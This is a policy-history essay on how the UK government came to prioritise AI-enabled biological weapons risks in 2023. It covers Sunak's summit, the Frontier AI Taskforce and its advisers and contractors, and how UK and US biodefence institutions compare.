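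Some of the change concerns priorities more than budgets. The NIH institute for infectious diseases kept its $6.5 billion in 2026, but CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports that the institute's staff were told to stop presenting their work as biodefence or pandemic preparedness. An institute's budget can therefore stay level while biodefence becomes a lower priority there.

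### A few coordinated bodies against many separate ones

American biodefence agencies have their own budgets, laws and supporters in Congress. The law requires ASPR to send its countermeasures plan to four congressional committees, two in each chamber, even though the plan covers only part of one department. A legislator can protect a laboratory without asking whether another agency already does the same work. In an early budget, the Trump administration proposed closing the Homeland Security laboratory at Fort Detrick by September 2018, but the laboratory stayed open.

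Dependence on Congress also has risks. In October 2023, a few weeks before governments met at Bletchley to discuss AI, Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, part of the larger US apparatus, was facing closure because its legal authority would expire on 21 December. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reports that hundreds of employees stood to lose their jobs.

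Reformers have wanted stronger central direction of US biodefence for years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) called for a single federal budget request for biodefence, with the vice president setting the main priorities. Eight years later, Friedrichs and his colleagues were still recommending a White House office with authority over biodefence budgets, and they complained that no single body oversees the safety of American biological laboratories. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav, a medical supplies expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticised the 2026 countermeasures budget, arguing that scattered responsibility makes agencies compete and stops the government from setting clear priorities.

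Britain has fewer biodefence bodies than the US and clearer central coordination. The 2023 strategy gave biological security a lead minister, who reports to Parliament each year, and a task force in the Cabinet Office. Senior officials from the departments meet every quarter to review progress. But the Cabinet Office has far more power to coordinate than to spend. The cross-government Integrated Security Fund set aside £15 million to fill gaps in biological security, equal to 1 per cent of the £1.5 billion. Three departments share the goal of reducing the spread of infectious disease, which suggests that there is no single chain of command.

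A small system with one coordinating office gives a minister or adviser fewer people to persuade. That could help explain how a new risk quickly became a priority in Britain without a large budget, although it does not show who did the persuading.

### Whether smaller also means less able

Britain is clearly less able than the US to develop and stockpile medicines. By March 2026, the US agency BARDA had supported products that won 110 FDA approvals, licences or clearances. Britain has no body on that scale and depends more on partnerships with companies, such as its ten-year agreement with Moderna. Former prime minister Tony Blair and former foreign secretary William Hague proposed a British fund modelled partly on one of BARDA's programmes (Blair and Hague, 2025, *A New National Purpose*).

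Blair and Hague also called the 2023 strategy "world-leading" but criticised its delivery. They thought that its first year had gone more slowly than expected and that some departments had concentrated on chronic problems at the expense of sudden ones, such as a severe pandemic or an engineered germ. They warned that laboratory capacity was deteriorating. These criticisms supported their own proposal that ministers reorganise Whitehall around a national biosecurity adviser, but they also credited the Starmer government with stepping up delivery.

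The official record since then is mixed. In July 2026 ministers reported progress on all 15 goals and said they were on track to meet their medium-term commitments by 2028, but this was their own assessment. They had promised to expand a hospital programme from 10 NHS trusts to up to 30, and it had reached 18 sites. The programme identifies infections from the genetic material in patients' samples. The business case for UKHSA's new centre at Harlow had still not received final approval. The strategy's target is for Britain to be resilient to biological threats by 2030, four years before the Weybridge centre is due to be complete.

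Britain has done better at tasks that need a few specialists and good access to information. Fourteen departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, and officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. British scientists also worked with four European countries to identify the toxin that killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Friedrichs and his colleagues, by contrast, describe American surveillance data as poorly integrated, and note that some public health offices still share data by fax.

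Much of the American money would not help anyone notice a new danger from AI. About 90 per cent of the health department's $6.7 billion goes to NIH, BARDA and the stockpile, which research, develop and store medical products. According to an older analysis by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reported in FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, only 2 per cent of federal biodefence money went on preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. That share may have changed in the two decades since, but on these figures the US built its apparatus mainly to cope with an attack, whereas testing whether AI models can help with weapons is preventive work.

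The size of a government's budget can matter little for prevention, as with rules on synthetic DNA. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus might still need to order its genetic material from a company, and screening those orders costs governments very little. By 2026 neither country had a general legal duty to screen. British ministers were still deciding whether to turn their guidance into law, and the CSIS working group was still asking Congress to require American institutions to buy only from companies that screen.

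## Did Downing Street and ministers choose the priority?

There is good evidence that Rishi Sunak and his office chose to act on frontier AI in 2023, but weaker evidence that they chose to focus on biological weapons. Other people had already warned them about that danger and several others, and Sunak gave it more weight than the government's own analysts did. Biology also suited the summit's diplomacy, because governments as different as Britain's and China's could agree on keeping biological weapons from terrorists. But people in the British government were worried about AI and biology before the summit negotiations began.

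### The company heads at No 10

Ministers set up the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before the best-known meeting about risk. Its main purpose then, going by the March white paper, was still to build British capability in AI. Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, helped to design it, according to a profile in TIME. He and his colleagues modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

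On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Chloe Smith attended as science secretary, a post Donelan held before and after her. The joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not mention biological weapons, though they may have come up under national security.

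The fullest account of the meeting is in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of it. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release. However, the declaration was not published until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have combined two conversations.

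Sunak gives the company heads more of the credit. On Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he described talking to the three men as the "particular moment that led to the summit". In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled them telling him that AI was accelerating faster than even they had expected, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that he now has advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, which give him some reason to speak well of the industry. Still, politicians usually prefer to claim credit for an idea themselves, and the two versions are compatible, since he may have asked about the risks and been alarmed by the answers.

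None of these accounts mentions biology. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023, but about whether AI posed an existential threat.

### A short line to the prime minister

Sunak announced the summit in June. By then hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the declaration on extinction, and policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The same month ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Taskforce. The UK Government announced at the time that he would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, which is very direct access for the head of a new team inside a department.

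No 10 also supplied people to lead the work. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, led the work on both the summit and the new institute, according to the UK Government biography *Henry De Zoete*. De Zoete is now the institute's director.

Donelan's clearest contribution was recruiting Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused a PhD to join her department in April. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. He credited Rajkumar with materially influencing many of the government's AI safety efforts.

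A department with one such specialist was unlikely to have set up a summit and a testing institute by itself in just over five months. Sunak's interest explains the speed better than anything else in the record. Clifford later told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and China, that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that time to act was limited. Sunak also thought Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. He told Elliott that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through government from Downing Street, and that AI should be one of them.

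The government backed its speeches with funding. A week after the summit, Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology in Donelan's department, told MPs that the £100 million would cover that financial year and the next. He added that the government had promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

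### What the companies could and could not get

The companies influenced how the government would test their models. On 12 June Sunak announced that they would give "early or priority access", and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what this meant. According to TIME, the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the companies considered unacceptable. Officials decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than winning the argument, and they dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They admitted privately that they should never have asked. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests.

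It is harder to establish whether the companies also influenced what the government tested for. A focus on terrorists suits them in one respect, because a criminal would share the blame for any harm, whereas the developer is more plainly at fault for a biased or unreliable model. But the same focus gave the government its best argument for examining their products before release. Clifford told MPs that private companies knew too little about extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. An industry choosing a risk purely for its own convenience would probably have avoided one that brought in the security services.

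Hogarth also had a personal connection to Anthropic as an early investor. The New York Times reports that he sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest. The sale cost him a great deal, because the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed his financial interest, but he may well have kept the views about AI that led him to invest.

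### Who named biological weapons

The record suggests that ministers did not choose biology themselves, since officials and an adviser raised it first. Officials put "AI biosecurity risks" into the March white paper without explaining them. On 5 June Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, told TalkTV, "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons," as quoted in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). His other example was large-scale cyber attacks. More than four months later, Sunak put chemical and biological weapons first in his speech at the Royal Society.

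Clifford was close to the prime minister but had no background in biosecurity. He introduced his examples by saying people "in the industry" often divided AI's risks into near-term and long-term ones, which suggests that he got the idea from AI companies and the people around them. He was more alarming in June than in November, when he told MPs that the risk from current models was "relatively low" and that it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish.

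Biological weapons seem to have been his usual example of a catastrophe. At the same hearing, he told MPs that the Bletchley Declaration covered whether AI could help a terrorist build a bioweapon, although the declaration does not mention weapons.

Donelan's department gave biology a prominent place on 4 September, when she opened formal preparations for the summit. The government's announcement listed five objectives, and its only example of a dangerous ability was giving more people access to information that "could undermine biosecurity". That week Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's other representative for the summit, began talks with foreign governments and AI companies. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's school of government. Clifford, who served for only about ten weeks, told MPs that both men had been "hauled in from outside".

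Oliver Dowden, the minister with the closest connection to biodefence, had launched the Biological Security Strategy in June, but he did not make biological misuse his main point when he spoke about AI at the United Nations on 22 September. He said the summit would look at the risk of "losing control of the machines", and LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) opened with that remark. He may have mentioned biology elsewhere in the speech.

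### The tool that proposed 40,000 molecules

That September the Guardian reported that British officials had been alarmed by, among other things, a 2022 demonstration in which an AI tool suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours, according to a summary of the story by the agency BANG Media, *AI summit to focus on fears it will be used by terrorists*, on kiji.is. Some of the molecules resembled VX, the most potent nerve agent ever developed. The scientists had taken software for finding medicines and reversed part of its scoring, so that it favoured poisonous molecules instead of rejecting them. They did not make any of the molecules.

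The demonstration understandably impressed people in government, given the large number, the short time and security officials' familiarity with VX. But VX is a chemical weapon that poisons only the people exposed to it, while some biological agents spread from person to person. The demonstration also provides little evidence about whether AI could help anyone grow, alter or release a germ. Experts ran it using a specialised program, not a general-purpose chatbot of the kind the Taskforce was preparing to test.

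In its introduction to the summit, the UK Government wrote that a few of the harms it had in mind might come from "very specific narrow systems" rather than frontier models. The demonstration of such a tool was therefore within the summit's scope, but it was poor evidence for making biology the leading example of what a frontier model might do.

Government sources also told the Guardian they feared a more elaborate scenario, in which a criminal or terrorist uses AI to work out the ingredients of a bioweapon, then sends them to a robotic laboratory that mixes and dispatches them without human oversight. Mixing ingredients is closer to making a chemical poison than to growing a pathogen. Smith complained that American commanders mistook experience with chemicals for expertise in biology, and the same may be true here, although a newspaper's paraphrase of anonymous sources is weak evidence of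 what anyone thought.

The same report has some evidence that the warnings came from industry. Benedict Macon-Cooney, the chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute, named biosecurity and autonomous weapons as problems that needed answers. He said many people in the AI industry had told politicians that these were real risks, and that the politicians now had to respond. He was an outsider with a policy report of his own to promote, but his account fits Clifford's remark in June and Sunak's speech in October. In that speech, Sunak argued that when so many of the biggest developers warned of the risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously and act.

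### Terrorists as common ground

A summit that included both China and the United States needed to focus on dangers that no government would take as an accusation. Terrorism fits because every state attending wants to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and none has to discuss its own laboratories or hackers. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), officials wrote that the summit would focus on misuse "by non-state actors", with cyber attacks and the design of bioweapons as examples. They did not give diplomacy as the reason for this focus.

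Sunak cared about having China at Bletchley. He defended the invitation in his October speech, arguing that no AI strategy could be serious without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the decision was unpopular with some people in Sunak's own party. Having taken that risk, the government had good reason to avoid a public quarrel with China at the summit.

Clifford's evidence to MPs also suggests that misuse was fairly easy to agree on. When the committee's chair asked what had been hardest to agree on, he named open-source models, whether bias and economic harm count as safety, and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later argued that British and Chinese security interests had aligned on the risk of mass casualties from advanced AI that non-state actors could misuse or that could "go rogue". A speaker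 at an event recorded in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that Washington and Beijing both worry about non-state groups having biological weapons.

The argument explains the emphasis on terrorists better than the emphasis on biology. Cyber attacks also become a much less awkward subject once states are left out, and CSIS noted that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only non-state actors. The European Commission wanted to focus on cyber attacks and loss of control, according to documents seen before the summit and reported by Fortune (2023). A draft of the summit's statement attributed the most significant risks to intentional misuse and problems of control. Britain could have reached an agreement on misuse with cyber attacks as the main example. Biology's particular advantage was that a treaty already banned biological weapons.

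The order of events also counts against diplomacy as the origin of the concern. Clifford had named bioweapons in June, and Donelan's department had chosen biosecurity as its example by the time Clifford began talks with other countries in September. When he went to Beijing, he was surprised by how closely the Chinese list of risks matched the Western one. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI talked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about AI systems that copy themselves. If British officials had chosen their risks because they knew China shared them, Clifford, as their chief negotiator, should not have been surprised.

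The British also kept the most sensitive work away from China. On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a session for "like-minded" countries and companies on testing new models for extreme risks, while Donelan chaired a separate one that China attended. Clifford told MPs that Chinese and Western companies served different markets, and that the testing was too intrusive to discuss with a government outside Britain's security partnerships. He told ChinaTalk that the government had always expected the global part of the agreement to be thin. Diplomacy may therefore explain why countries so easily included biology in a joint declaration, but it does little to explain why Britain built an institute to test models for biological risks.

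### Choosing among many warnings

The ministerial explanation could hold even if Sunak took the idea from someone else. In 2023 he heard warnings about lost jobs, biased algorithms, fraud, faked videos, cyber attacks, bioweapons and human extinction, most of them backed by respected experts. Deciding which of these deserved a summit and £100 million was a political choice, and another prime minister could have heard the same warnings and chosen differently. The best evidence for this is Sunak's October speech, in which he departed from the order of risks in the intelligence-based annex.

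This is a good reply, and it fits the role of political entrepreneur that later scholars added to Kingdon's theory. But it probably gives Sunak too much credit for the choice of biology. The US government took up the same subject within days of his speech. President Biden's order on AI was mostly general, but CSIS noted that biosecurity was one of the few areas where it was specific. Companies had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower threshold of computing power than any other kind. Two governments with different leaders and very different institutions singled out the same danger at almost the same time, probably because they had been listening to some of the same people.

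Without Sunak, biological misuse would probably still have been on a British list of AI risks, as it had been in March. But his decision was necessary for the priority Britain gave it, because he provided the summit, the testing team and the direct line to Downing Street. Neither he nor the two men he sent to negotiate had a background in biological weapons. Someone else must have supplied the detail between May, when the joint statement referred generally to national security, and September, when the announcement gave biosecurity as its one example.

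## Did advisers and outside experts in biosecurity shape it?

Biosecurity specialists were lobbying the British government before it took up frontier AI, and they probably helped put AI and biology together on its list of risks. But none of them sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board, and most of the biological experts who worked for the Taskforce and the institute arrived after ministers had made biology a leading example.

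### An advisory board without a biosecurity specialist

Hogarth named the board's seven members in the Frontier AI Taskforce report of 7 September 2023. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. Three were senior national security officials: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a former technology investor. Clifford was vice chair. The seventh, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted her advice on how AI was affecting everyday medicine.

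The Taskforce's board had the head of GCHQ to advise on cyber attacks but nobody comparable for biology. If biological weapons had been the main reason for the Taskforce, Hogarth would probably have included someone from the UK Health Security Agency or Porton Down. The three security officials could ask colleagues who knew about biological weapons, so the board's membership is better evidence of who had authority than of whom the Taskforce consulted.

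Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Nate Burnikell, its head of safety, had worked in the joint No 10 and Cabinet Office Covid taskforce, according to his official biography. That experience may have made them quicker to believe that an unlikely biological disaster could happen. But planning a government's response to a pandemic teaches little about how to make a biological weapon, and Hogarth praised Ilott for building good teams rather than for knowing about biology.

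### Sandbrink's paper and his advice to government

Jonas Sandbrink is the most likely example of a biosecurity specialist with influence inside government. According to his European Leadership Network biography, he was recently a biological security adviser at the Cabinet Office and a biosecurity adviser to Google DeepMind, but it gives no dates for either post. Before that, he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on catastrophic risks.

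Sandbrink's dates at the Cabinet Office matter because it coordinated the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023. He could have connected AI with biology before ministers did if he was there that spring, but if he arrived in the autumn, he was helping the government respond to a priority it already had. His work for DeepMind suggests another way specialists could have influenced policy. Clifford and Sunak both said they had heard about the risks from people in the industry, and some of what they heard may have originally come from biosecurity specialists the companies had hired.

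The government's interest predated Sandbrink's paper. He tested ChatGPT for it in June 2023, more than two months after the publication of the white paper, which mentioned "AI biosecurity risks" without explaining them. Clifford was talking about bioweapons on television by 5 June.

Sandbrink argued in the paper that language models and biological design tools together could let more people carry out a worse kind of attack, especially if a chatbot could operate the design tool for someone who did not understand it.

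Besides passing on unwritten laboratory tricks, a chatbot might combine knowledge normally spread across specialists in several fields. Sandbrink also thought that AI could let a small group do the work of a large one, which matters because the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had trouble coordinating big teams in secret. Even if AI only makes laboratory work look easier, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

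These arguments rely heavily on imagining how past failures might have gone with better advice. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist overcome one of his laboratory failures, but acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons, and there is no way to test which mattered most.

Sandbrink also worried that if design tools made biological weapons more predictable, states might find such weapons more attractive. The United States had left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. British ministers did not take up this concern in public. They planned a summit, with China attending, about misuse by terrorists and criminals.

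Sandbrink wanted independent experts to test general-purpose models before release, and governments to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Britain soon built an institute to test models, but Sunak probably didn't get the idea from Sandbrink's paper, because he had announced the companies' promise of early access on 12 June, before the paper came out. Officials made several of Sandbrink's points in their October discussion paper, including the lack of a controlled comparison with web search and the danger of language models operating specialist software. Advisers like him could have shaped the government's thinking, but other people working on the subject were making the same points, so officials may have got them elsewhere.

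### What the research groups asked for

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was working on biosecurity and AI before the government connected them. The think tank said in *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work* that Rose would try to bring biological threats to the forefront of UK policy. Rose had trained in infectious disease epidemiology and been a research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. AI was another of CLTR's three areas of work, so a phrase like "AI biosecurity" would have come naturally to its staff. CLTR is therefore a plausible source for the line in the white paper, but there is no direct evidence that it was.

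Rose later moved to the AI Security Institute to lead its Chem Bio team, which tests models for chemical and biological risks. She was still at CLTR on 30 April 2024, when she gave evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering biology* (2024). She told peers that she had worked there for two years and that over the past year her work had narrowed to deliberate misuse, mainly DNA screening and the risks where AI meets the life sciences. Her focus on AI therefore began at about the same time as the government's, so CLTR may have been leading ministers, following them or, like them, responding to ChatGPT.

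CLTR and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, known as CSER, published a joint response to the Biological Security Strategy. They welcomed its promises to formalise biosecurity leadership within government, invest in detecting outbreaks and lead internationally on responsible innovation. They also asked for:

- reporting milestones and measurable targets for each of the 15 goals;
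- a plan for regulating responsible innovation;
- ways to find and use outside experts;
- a wider choice of measures for responding to biological events.

The summary of their response does not mention AI. These groups may have influenced the strategy, but their approval is weak evidence that they did, because campaigners tend to welcome what they can in government documents. They later got part of what they asked for. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) covered the first two years, and its report on the following year appeared in July 2026.

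By April 2024 the government had also given some specialists a formal role. Rose sat on its new Biosecurity Leadership Council with Piers Millett, who had spent much of his career at the United Nations working on the Biological Weapons Convention. Millett told peers that the council was advising on DNA screening. He said that before the council existed, a scientist uneasy about a colleague's questions could use an anonymous police tip line, but the threshold for using it was quite high.

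Millett also said that Britain's budget for work with foreign scientists to prevent misuse of biology "basically disappeared" between the 2018 and 2023 strategies, although he understood that the Ministry of Defence had money for it again. Britain had biosecurity specialists throughout those years, but they did not prevent the cut, so their presence alone cannot explain why the government acted so quickly on AI in 2023.

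DNA screening suggests a similar limit to the specialists' influence. Sandbrink, Rose and Millett all regarded it as an important safeguard, but ministers had still not made it a legal duty by 2026. The specialists got their way much faster on testing AI models, where the prime minister already wanted to act and ministers set up a testing body within months.

Rose was fairly cautious about what AI could do. She told peers that she would not expect someone with undergraduate training in biology to be able to engineer a more dangerous pathogen, and that a would-be attacker has to complete a series of steps, so one piece of useful information is not enough. She thought chatbots might help most with troubleshooting, when an experiment fails and a beginner would normally ask a senior colleague. In the CLTR report *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose trace the path from malicious intention to the release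 of a weapon, and warn against both overstating the risk and missing it. Starting from intention is more typical of biosecurity practitioners than of AI risk researchers.

### Buying expertise from the United States

The Frontier AI Taskforce brought in American organisations to help with its first tests. In September it announced that it would work with Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, but it did not mention biology or say what it would pay them. By the end of October it had 11 partners, some of which it described as experts in biosecurity.

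One source of outside expertise was Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy with experience in public health, biodefence and homeland security. The firm's task was to find out whether language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, which lists the firm's government contracts, dates the first to 18 October 2023 and values it at £52,776. That date was six weeks after Donelan's department had used biosecurity as its example of a dangerous ability.

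Gryphon's first contract was small beside others that autumn. The government's public register lists a £487,325 contract for Faculty, a British AI company that was studying how much language models could help a novice do harm (Contracts Finder, 2023). It also lists a £406,100 contract for Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, for six weeks' work developing tests of models' cyber abilities (Contracts Finder, 2023). Gryphon got less than 6 per cent of the money in these three contracts, though Faculty's project may have included some biology.

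Gryphon's role grew after the summit. In December the department gave it a second contract without a competition, and later extended it by four weeks. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the extension raised the price from about £268,000 to £392,487, more than seven times the value of the first contract.

Britain's use of outside expertise does not show that it lacked biologists who understood weapons, since it also hired a New York firm for cyber tests despite having GCHQ. The scarcer skill in 2023 was probably designing tests for language models, which very few people in any country had done. Gryphon could also draw on its work for the American government. If it did, Britain benefited from the much larger US biodefence apparatus without paying for one that size, and the size of a country's own apparatus is a poor guide to the expertise it can use.

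The institute soon hired suppliers with London addresses. In July 2024 it chose Deloitte from four bidders to write automated tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, for £400,000, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Deloitte is a global firm, so its biologists may have worked elsewhere. In August a company belonging to Imperial College London won a £210,281 contract for a laboratory trial comparing people who had help from a web search, a language model or a human expert, according to Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Officials had lacked this kind of controlled study in October 2023, when Sunak put the risk first in his speech, and the government commissioned a proper measurement of it about ten months later.

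By summer 2026 the AI Security Institute had its own virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts. It advertised a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post, paying up to £145,000 a year, to study specialised biological models, a sign that its work had spread well beyond chatbots.

RAND may also help explain why Britain and the United States took up the same risk at almost the same time. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says RAND heavily shaped President Biden's order on AI, and the British Taskforce had named RAND as a partner the month before the order. But Rose told peers that early work by RAND and OpenAI had found AI not particularly helpful for planning a biological attack.

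### The charge against effective altruism

Some journalists argued that a network connected with effective altruism had steered the government's agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most beneficial ways to use money and time, and many of its members prioritise preventing pandemics and AI disasters. Its largest funder in these fields was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

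Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the non-profit group The Citizens, names several links:

- Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then his employer. Its executive director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, now advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), one of the Taskforce's partners.
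- David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan the Taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from organisations in the movement. He had also helped to obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Bengio's research institute.
- Mila had received several million dollars from Google.
- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had investors who included two founders of DeepMind.

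Byline Times also cited a Politico story that raised concerns about ARC and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) was much harsher, and claimed that followers of "fringe ideologies", with money from Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken over Westminster.

The science department did not respond to Byline Times' questions. Hogarth had written in the September report that all appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, but this does not settle whether the advisers' range of views was too narrow. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, Hogarth said that it had focused on security "from the start", but Fortune (2025) noted that it had also worked on bias and the manipulation of public opinion. In the American version of the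 dispute, Roytburg (2025) quotes a defender of the movement who laughed at the idea that the movement was a cult and said it saved 50,000 lives a year. That may be a good answer to the insult, but the movement could save many lives and still have too much influence over AI policy.

The links are real, but they don't all support the same charge. Clifford's and Bengio's financial links in the article are mostly with Google or DeepMind's founders, so they are better evidence of industry influence. So is Clifford's later job at Anthropic, which openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* criticises. Christiano and Krueger have closer links to effective altruism, but they work on AI alignment, which is about making AI systems act as people intend. If they had steered the agenda towards their own subject, loss of control should have come first, but Sunak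 put it last in his October speech.

Byline Times did not mention the links that offer better evidence for biology. Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, and The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports that it also gave RAND $25 million. The same foundation was therefore supporting both the British researcher who set out the risk most clearly and an American organisation that helped to test for it. A funder can shape a policy debate without telling anyone what to conclude, by deciding which questions people have time to study. If Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI and unemployment on the same scale, ministers might have heard more about that.

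A fairly small group of people with similar ideas and funding supplied much of the expertise, at a time when ministers had few other places to get it. That is a fair criticism, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the network controlled the result. Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative, and Rose told Parliament that the early studies had found little effect, which they wouldn't have done if they were trying to frighten the government into action. The concern about pandemics also isn't wrong just because the movement shares it.

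### Whether the specialists came before the priority

| Date | Biosecurity specialists | The government |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | Rose joins CLTR | No frontier AI team yet |
| March 2023 | CLTR already works on both AI and biosecurity | White paper mentions "AI biosecurity risks" |
| June 2023 | Sandbrink tests ChatGPT for his paper | Clifford warns of bioweapons; Dowden launches the Biological Security Strategy |
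| September 2023 | RAND becomes a Taskforce partner | Biosecurity is the one example of a dangerous ability; the first advisory board has no biosecurity specialist |
| October 2023 | Gryphon gets its first contract | Sunak puts chemical and biological weapons first |
| April 2024 | Rose is still at CLTR | The AI Safety Institute is five months old |
| July and August 2024 | Deloitte and Imperial win contracts | The institute commissions tests and a laboratory trial |

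Specialists outside government were active before ministers made biological misuse a priority, but the Taskforce and institute hired most of their specialists because of that decision. Gryphon, Deloitte, Imperial and Rose worked on tests that ministers had already decided to fund, so their work on these tests could not have persuaded ministers to choose biology. It could still affect how much the institute learned and how seriously later ministers took its results.

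Sandbrink's influence is harder to judge because his time at the Cabinet Office is undated. The official behind the March white paper's reference to biosecurity is unnamed and may have got the idea from CLTR, an AI company or a colleague who worked on weapons. On the public evidence, the policy's focus on biological misuse cannot be credited to any single adviser.

Together, though, the specialists probably made a large difference. Clifford and Sunak had no background in biology. Without people who had already worked out how a chatbot might help with a biological weapon, they would have had only a vague fear, compared with much better evidence on cyber attacks. Britain would probably still have held a summit and tested frontier models, but it might well have made cyber attacks and loss of control the two main subjects, as the European Commission wanted, and only monitored biological risks.

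## What did Dstl, Porton Down and earlier security strategies contribute?

When ministers took up frontier AI in 2023, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) already employed specialists in chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. In 2025 the government announced that Dstl would help assess the risks of AI, but there is little public evidence that Dstl helped make biological misuse a priority in 2023. The security strategies written since 2018, however, had given officials a category for the new risk.

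### Porton Down since 1916

The War Office opened Porton Down in 1916, a year after German troops released chlorine gas at Ypres. Its scientists developed poison gases and respirators for British troops. In 1940 a new group under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes began work on biological weapons. They tested anthrax bombs on sheep on the Scottish island of Gruinard and made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, which the RAF could have dropped on German farmland. Britain never used the cakes, but the bomb tests left Gruinard off limits until 1990.

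After the war Porton's chemists turned to nerve agents, which German scientists had discovered. In 1953 they put sarin on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, and killed him. An inquest jury ruled the killing unlawful in 2004. VX, the nerve agent in the AI demonstration that alarmed officials in 2023, also dates from this period. It came out of British pesticide research, which Porton took up and shared with the United States. The government gave up its plans for chemical weapons in 1956, and Porton's work has been defensive since.

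Dstl has run the defence laboratories at Porton Down since 2001. The 2023 Biological Security Strategy describes three parts of Dstl's biological work. Hazard assessment staff study existing and emerging threats, including how somemight deliver them, to inform intelligence assessments and policy. Another team analyses chemical and biological samples and tries to trace their origin, for use in diplomacy and criminal trials. Dstl also carries out most of an overseas programme that helps other countries keep dangerous pathogens secure.

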